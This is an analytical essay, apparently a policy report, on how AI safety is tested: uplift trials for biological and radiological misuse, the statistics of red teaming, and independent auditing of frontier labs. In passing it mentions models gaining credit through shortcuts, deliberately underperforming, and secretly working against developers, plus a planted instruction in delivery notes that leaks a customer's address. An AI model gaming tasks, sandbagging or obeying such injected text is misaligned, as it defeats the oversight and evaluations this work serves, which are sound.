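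Experts scored each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used the model. The researchers had decided beforehand that the model would count as providing *material uplift* if, on at least one measure, it raised scores for both new and revised plans by at least 10 per cent of the scale and the increases were unlikely to be due to chance.

In all four fields, experts rated between 19 and 69 per cent of the model-assisted work as expert-level, enough to exceed a separate threshold for the quality of the model's instruction. A red team that looked only at the model's output could reasonably have raised the alarm about all four. But when the researchers compared the results with those of the control groups, they found material uplift only in the radiological field. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, retested it by the same method, and found that it no longer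 exceeded the thresholds.

This is good evidence that a control group can change a conclusion. The result still depends on a strict rule, under which a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not count as giving material uplift. In at least one field, the effects on new and existing plans were in opposite directions. Amazon was also testing its own product, and the scores are experts' guesses about plans that nobody could be allowed to carry out.

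To get closer to real work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience in a secure laboratory over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them so that assessors could not tell which group had produced each one.

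The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the control group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. However, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the control group. At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the model group had reached that point. After seeing the low completion rates, the team devised a pooled analysis, which suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

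A company could have led with the cell results to alarm people or left them out to reassure them. Because Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome, readers can tell the planned result from the tentative findings that came later. The team also lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended but before anyone learned who was in which group. It reported this change, as CONSORT requires.

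The trial's planners had expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. So few did that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Of the 57 participants, the researchers randomly assigned the 47 with technical backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models.

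*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. Doctors wrongly assumed that the heart drugs of the 1980s would improve survival because they improved something easier to measure. Accuracy on a computer-based problem may be a similarly poor guide to success at a laboratory bench.

Novices' lack of manual skill is one possible reason for the gap, but probably not the only one. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better, so the small effect in 2025 is a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

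### Rare harms, new leads and changing models

Red teamers object that a trial measures the average effect on participants, while they look for rare cases. If a model made one participant in 77 far more dangerous and did nothing for the rest, the group's average would barely change. Researchers can partly address this by choosing a different outcome, such as the number of people who pass a dangerous threshold, and by recruiting different kinds of people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise, since organised groups can pool skills that a lone amateur lacks.

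Medicine has the same weakness. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing a single case. Doctors rely on reports made after the drug goes on sale to find the side effects that trials miss. Relying on reports after release may be tolerable when the harm is a chatbot inventing refund terms, but not when a model could help someone start an epidemic. For harms that severe, developers need people to search for the worst case before release, whatever the average result in a trial.

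Registering a plan in advance could hinder that search. Team A found the address leak on its sixth day by trying something in the delivery notes, which a plan fixed on the first day might not have mentioned. In the Japanese sample exercise, attacks that testers adapted or invented during the work produced three of the seven successes.

The usual reply is to explore freely first and fix the plan afterwards, much as drug researchers do between phase 1 and phase 3. Team A could spend two weeks attacking as it liked, then register a second test with 1,000 orders containing hidden instructions, 1,000 ordinary orders and a limit on leaked addresses. The second test should use new instructions, because those that worked during exploration may have worked by luck, and testing them again would not show whether the weakness is general. CONSORT also allows unplanned analyses, but authors must label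 them.

The second phase takes time, and some findings don't need it. If the chatbot has printed a stranger's address, the retailer should fix the leak that day. Drug researchers can likewise stop a trial early when patients are being harmed, and CONSORT lists the rules for stopping early among the items they should report.

The speed at which AI models change is a harder problem. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so the trial's result still applies to the pills that patients buy later. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One, working on a cybersecurity study, said that after an update the same model refused more requests than it had when the team began designing the experiment. Two new models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the participants received both.

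Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that developers keep a frozen copy of a model available until a study ends. This protects the study, but most people may be using a newer model by the time the results appear. A change control plan could help. The developer would run a fixed set of prompts on every new version, as Chang's team did with GPT-4o, and repeat the expensive trial with people only when the answers shift by more than an agreed amount. The retailer would also need a contract requiring its supplier to announce updates, because the retailer can't test changes it doesn't know about.

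Control groups are also getting harder to maintain, because almost anyone can use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the experimental drug elsewhere. Four of the 76 people in Hong's control group admitted occasionally using AI to help them study, even though AI tools were blocked on the laboratory's devices. Participants also know whether they have been given a model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

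It is also no longer obvious which tools the control group should have. If researchers compare each new model only with last year's, each increase in effect may look small even as the total becomes large. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Developers could use two control groups, one without any AI and one with the best model already on the market. The first would show the total effect of AI, and the second would show what the new model adds. Using both would cost more, and the studies that came up in the interviews were already small, with a median of 110 participants.

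Researchers disagree about whether these studies should resemble drug trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a pilot whose organisers decided that formal hypothesis tests made no sense for uplift. They preferred a detailed description of how people work with a model, because no regulator needed a yes-or-no answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) favours the trial model and offers 33 guidelines for such trials, which the STREAM checklist for AI evaluations does not cover. For new claims that AI caused an effect, it recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05.

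A description is probably enough for a researcher who wants to understand the risk, but a developer with a threshold to meet, like Amazon, needs a number. The stricter significance level, however, could make a safety test worse. Drug regulators make it hard to claim an effect because the error they fear most is approving a useless drug. In an uplift trial, the worse error is to miss a real effect and release a dangerous model. A stricter level makes that error more likely unless the researchers recruit about 70 per cent more people.

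The *non-inferiority trial*, a design used in medicine, would suit this case better. Researchers must show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and a small, inconclusive trial counts as a failure. A standard could likewise require a developer to show that its model raises people's success rate by less than an agreed amount. If the limit had been a doubling, the models in the laboratory trial would have failed. Slightly fewer people finished with them than without, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, so the trial did not rule out an increase above the limit.

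## Red teaming checked by independent auditors

A company that follows the rules of a drug trial in its red teaming can still choose and pay its own testers and withhold a result it dislikes. Registering the trial would expose the missing result only if somebody checked the register. Supporters of the auditing model think this control over testers and results is the weakest point in red teaming. They want a standard to settle who may test, who pays and what the testers may see before it deals with method.

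Suppose a planted instruction gets an address out of the retailer's chatbot once in every 100 attempts. The retailer hires five red teams, and each makes 100 attempts by a sound procedure. Any one team has about a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the chance that at least one of the five finds nothing is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.634⁵). The retailer could publish that team's report alone, and everything in it would be true. Stricter rules on how to attack a chatbot would not help a reader notice the omission, but an auditor with access to the retailer's contracts and invoices would find the other four teams.

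Company accounts raise the same problem, so listed companies must let outside accountants examine their books. Most places have no equivalent requirement for AI. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speech by Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence. She described a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

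### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' staff do some of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of every design, so it authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays its *authorised representatives*, but they are supposed to act for the FAA.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

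After an inquiry, the US House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumed a response time of about four seconds. The pilot called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Boeing's testing had therefore revealed a deadly weakness six years before the first crash, and a better test method would not have got the finding to the regulator.

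Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while the certification was under way. According to the committee, 39 per cent of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work in 2018, according to an FAA official whom *The New York Times* cited in 2019. Critics often use this figure, but it covers all of Boeing's work in the year after the MAX was approved, so it shows how far delegation had gone at Boeing but not how much of the MAX the company's own staff had approved.

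Airliners became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation, so it did not always end this way. Congress kept the system in its December 2020 reforms but required the FAA to approve each representative and prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work. The case is strong evidence that people who check their employer's product need protection from their employer. It is weaker evidence about outside auditors, who don't work for the company they audit but may still depend on it for their next contract.

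### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for AI. It proposes that outside experts check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The experts would need deep access to non-public information. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work, but they also know its present limits well.

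The proposal covers developers of *frontier* systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The retailer falls outside the proposal because it only uses another company's model. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business like the retailer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model it uses.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. The retailer's supplier might protect its public model well while its engineers use a version with fewer safeguards. It might relax a filter the week after a red team tested it. Or it might run a secure public service but store the model on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy it and use it without any filters.

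No audit could rule out all of this at once, so the proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, so a company could receive a damning report at the highest level. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through its normal interface, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
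| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Secret systems or training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
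| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities and do some limited red teaming, but they mostly trust the company's written statements. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues say one of the first audits at this level was a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by the evaluation organisation METR.

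AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, red team the system much more thoroughly, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They also compare written policies with what employees say happens. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors could expect to catch a developer that hired five red teams and reported the results of only one. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

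At AAL-3, auditors could look into anything that concerned them and would watch major decisions as the company made them. Someone other than the company would have to pay their fees. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company is trying to cheat, such as two rival governments that have signed a treaty. Several teams would work independently, and red teams would attack the monitoring equipment to see whether they could fool it.

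In January 2026 neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible. Auditors would have to show that nobody had hidden anything important, yet an employee can switch off a safety feature with one small change or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for nearly all of a company's computing power would limit what it could hide, but this is technically difficult. Auditors also need to see the information that companies most want to protect. Secure hardware can let two parties run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small models that no customer used. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a fact about a model without revealing the model, but they take too much computing power at full scale. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments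 began soon.

### Who would qualify, and who would check them

Banking regulators already set minimum experience for people who simulate attacks. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar requirement for AI auditors, in the form of tiered credentials. Every candidate would first show a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions. An organisation could earn accreditation if it had enough qualified staff and good quality control. People without a credential could still do limited technical work, which would let university researchers learn the job.

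Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between a lab and an auditing firm would have to wait before working on the same company. In other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. AI might need a looser limit because there are so few frontier developers.

An "auditor of auditors" would enforce these rules. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the auditor Arthur Andersen failed to detect false accounts at its client Enron, an energy company. The AI version would be a non-profit that could pay higher salaries than a government agency. It would write standards, inspect finished audits and withdraw credentials, and a government would have final approval of its standards. Most importantly for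 red teaming, it could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reached the same conclusion.

### When the state should test

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ask which tests a government should carry out itself. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields including aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They divided each audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies only assess the auditors.

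Four conditions tended to go with more public involvement: outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were costly to check, and the necessary information was sensitive. A market with only a few large companies had a similar effect. Stein and colleagues turn this into a rule with three steps:

1. For each part of an audit, judge how strongly the four conditions apply.
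2. Where they apply weakly, find out who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work most efficiently, or could acquire them.
3. Assign each task accordingly, with public bodies directly involved where the conditions apply strongly.

By this rule, a private firm could attack the retailer's chatbot through its chat window. A public body should be directly involved when testers need to see inside a model that might help someone make a virus. Private firms under public oversight could also audit a developer's management and ordinary security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a market as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work.

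The rule describes how governments divide the work, but the comparison did not measure whether that division improves safety. This matters because aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet Boeing's employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX.

Brundage and colleagues would leave more to private auditors. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to hold too much power over AI. But they also report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which weakens their point about hiring. The case for direct government testing seems stronger for tests that involve weapons, because governments hold secret information that private auditors may never see. Private firms could run most other tests, provided a public body can punish poor work.

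### What evaluators can do now

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models for several years, usually under private contracts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says these evaluators can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The group recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when to use it.

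OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to say whether they are testing what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. It recommends choosing the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry, to suit that claim. A comparison needs the same tasks and budget for every model, with either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. A test of ability needs the harness with which the model performs best, and a test of safeguards needs the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could carry out.

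A model's score also depends on how much text it can process during the test. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million tokens (fragments of text) to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. The OpenAI playbook says evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound.

It also asks evaluators to check for five things that can distort a score:

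- the model gets credit through a shortcut
- the model refuses the task
- the model has seen the answers before
- the task is faulty
- the model deliberately does badly

Checking whether a model's successes depended on shortcuts can change the results substantially. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that depended on shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours.

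This is good advice on method, but the playbook does not cover who chooses the evaluator or who pays. All five of the retailer's red teams could have followed it. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, does address independence. METR, the research organisation Transluce and six other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under AEF-1 must not depend on the results, and evaluators should choose their own methods. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on their access or on what they may publish.

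METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Readers therefore know that these teams could have changed the evaluation, but not whether or how they did.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with employee-like access. Negotiations over publication were difficult, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of October 5. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

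Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in this tier. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier.

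OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying how models work internally during training. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which differ from METR's terms at Anthropic.

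| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
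| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. The ban on seeing model architecture rules out AAL-3, which requires full access to every model.

OpenAI's arrangement drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent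 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI also often approves the team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's objection. An auditor who can interview only people the company has approved will have trouble finding employees like those who knew about Boeing's simulator session.

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes using independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that leaders of other major labs signed it too, and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and what the public learns.

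### Auditors paid by the audited

Critics of this approach point to Enron, which in 2000 paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor with that much to lose has a reason not to look too closely. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

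An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits of industrial plants there. Plants normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

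The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of a language model. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the accounting scandals because it had a control group.

AI companies could copy the design fairly easily. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that they pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. The fund would need independent managers to assign the auditors, or the companies would still be choosing their own. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. That would work better for ordinary losses than for disasters so large that the insurer could not pay the claims.

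Changing who pays auditors does not make them fully independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but it can't do its work unless they give it access. As long as access is voluntary, a company can decline to renew an arrangement with an evaluator that embarrassed it. Only a legal right of access, like that of a bank examiner, would remove the pressure to avoid embarrassing companies.

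### Too few auditors, too many boxes

Auditors' limited capacity is a more immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Three outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI in summer 2026 had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

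The usual reply is that a large accounting or testing firm can manage the audit while small specialist groups do the technical work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Money can pay for training, but experience takes years to gain, and many of the people who have it own shares in AI companies. If a law required AAL-2 audits of every frontier developer next year, some of the auditors would probably be unqualified. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for this shortage by requiring outside evaluation only if the developer can find a qualified evaluator.

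Auditing can also turn into box-ticking. An audit firm that has to defend its work will prefer a question with a clear answer, such as whether the company held a red team exercise, to the question of whether the exercise was any good. Inspecting the auditors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. By 2023 the PCAOB had been at work for two decades, yet its inspectors reported that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed that year, the auditors had not collected enough evidence for their opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors concentrate on risky ones.

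Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen their search when something looks wrong. They also consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new kinds of failure. Besides confirming that a red team report exists, an auditor of the retailer could therefore rerun ten attacks from the testers' logs on the live chatbot, including some that failed, and then spend a few days trying attacks of her own.

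## What red team results can prove

Team A got the retailer's chatbot to leak one address, which proved that it can leak. If the auditor spends her few days attacking the chatbot and every attack fails, her result doesn't rule out a leak. According to CSET, red teaming in general can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none.

A red team finding proves something only if the attack really worked. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching judges in most such programs flag about 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of harmless replies. If 10 of 1,000 attacks really work, such a judge would flag 9 of them along with 297 harmless replies, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged replies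 would be real successes. This is why the Japanese guide calls for experts to check automated results by hand.

Even a confirmed finding does not show how often the failure will happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure and estimating its probability are separate tasks. A model that leaked an address during red teaming might do so once in 50 attempts or once in a million.

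### No failures in 3,000 attempts

A clean result can still limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. Suppose the chatbot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through n attempts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run became too unlikely to believe, and they usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

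(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent and representative trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Drug regulators require companies to use this rule when a suspected side effect did not appear in any clinical trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

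| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

So a model that shows no failures in 3,000 attempts could still fail a million times in a billion uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test does not show that. A billion uses is realistic for a popular model, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that even one-in-a-billion failures could add up if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

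For common harms, a clean run, meaning one with no harmful replies, can be strong evidence of a lower harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean run is about 14 times as likely if a model's harm rate is 0.5 per cent as it is if the rate is 1 per cent, and it is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply would be. But a clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would have a clean run 59 per cent of the time.

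### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 explained why engineers couldn't avoid this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

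Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving that three particular versions fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system.

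*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much confidence an observer should gain from watching a program work. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability and the program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must have almost all of that confidence before the test begins.

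That belief could come from other evidence, such as a good record with similar products or a mathematical proof about the design. Littlewood and Strigini found that each kind of evidence helps, but not enough. Suppose a development method has produced five products and all five succeeded. An observer with no other information should put the chance that the sixth succeeds at 6/7, or about 86 per cent, which is far short of one failure in a billion hours.

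They also showed how slowly debugging improves reliability. Between the 40th and 130th failures in one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

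In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held, though they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible. But the longer the test, the more it matters whether the test equipment is sound and detects every failure. This applies strongly to language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and might manage three million attempts, but something has to judge all three million replies. If that judge misses a certain kind of failure, the results will show no failures of that kind, however long the test runs.

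### Why attacks are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the use that matters. Red team attempts usually meet neither condition.

Testers choose their attacks for variety and to find weak points. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as *coverage*, a view of all the ways a system could cause harm. The retailer's ordinary customers would probably cause fewer failures per message than its testers do, while a determined thief might cause more. No number of clean attempts can show that a failure is rare if the test could not produce it. Team B's chatbot had no accounts attached, so even a million sessions would have taught the team nothing about leaked addresses.

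Attempts also resemble one another. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 120 basic attacks, each reworded 25 times. A chatbot that resists one wording will probably resist the next, so the rewordings add less information than new attacks would. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per basic attack and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 attempts count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 per cent.

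The biggest problem is that a good tester bases each message on the last reply. If she sends 100 messages this way, Kaur counts them as one trial, because they form a single campaign. Counted like this, 3,000 messages might amount to 30 campaigns. If all 30 are unsuccessful, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be almost one in ten. The system's failure rate also changes after release, because an attacker who finds a method that works can repeat it and post it online for others.

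Adaptive testing partly makes up for this, because one skilled campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would break into 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Its failure to break into a system multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the team would still break into 90 per cent of unsafe systems but also 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the team tells the two kinds of system apart, which a high success rate alone does not show.

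Kaur's rates are invented for illustration, and few developers measure real ones. To measure the 90 per cent, the retailer could plant a known flaw in a copy of its chatbot and count how many teams find it without being told about it. Kaur calls this a positive control. It would provide some of the evidence of search quality that the AI Security Institute wants in safety cases. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The 10 per cent is harder to measure because nobody has a chatbot that is known to be acceptable.

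### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Some methods use the findings to estimate what the testers missed. The simplest comes from ecologists, who catch some fish, mark them, release them and count how many of them turn up in the next catch. Software engineers later adapted it to code inspections by two independent reviewers, as *Context Engineering* (2026) recounts.

Suppose one of the retailer's red teams finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 flaws on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, then the first team found about 40 per cent of the total, which must be about 100:

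40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 still unfound. The estimate is rough, since an overlap of 8 would have given a total of 150 and an overlap of 16 a total of 75.

The method assumes that:

- the teams work independently
- the chatbot does not change between the two exercises
- both teams use the same rule for deciding when two findings are the same flaw
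- the flaws that one team finds are no easier than average for the other

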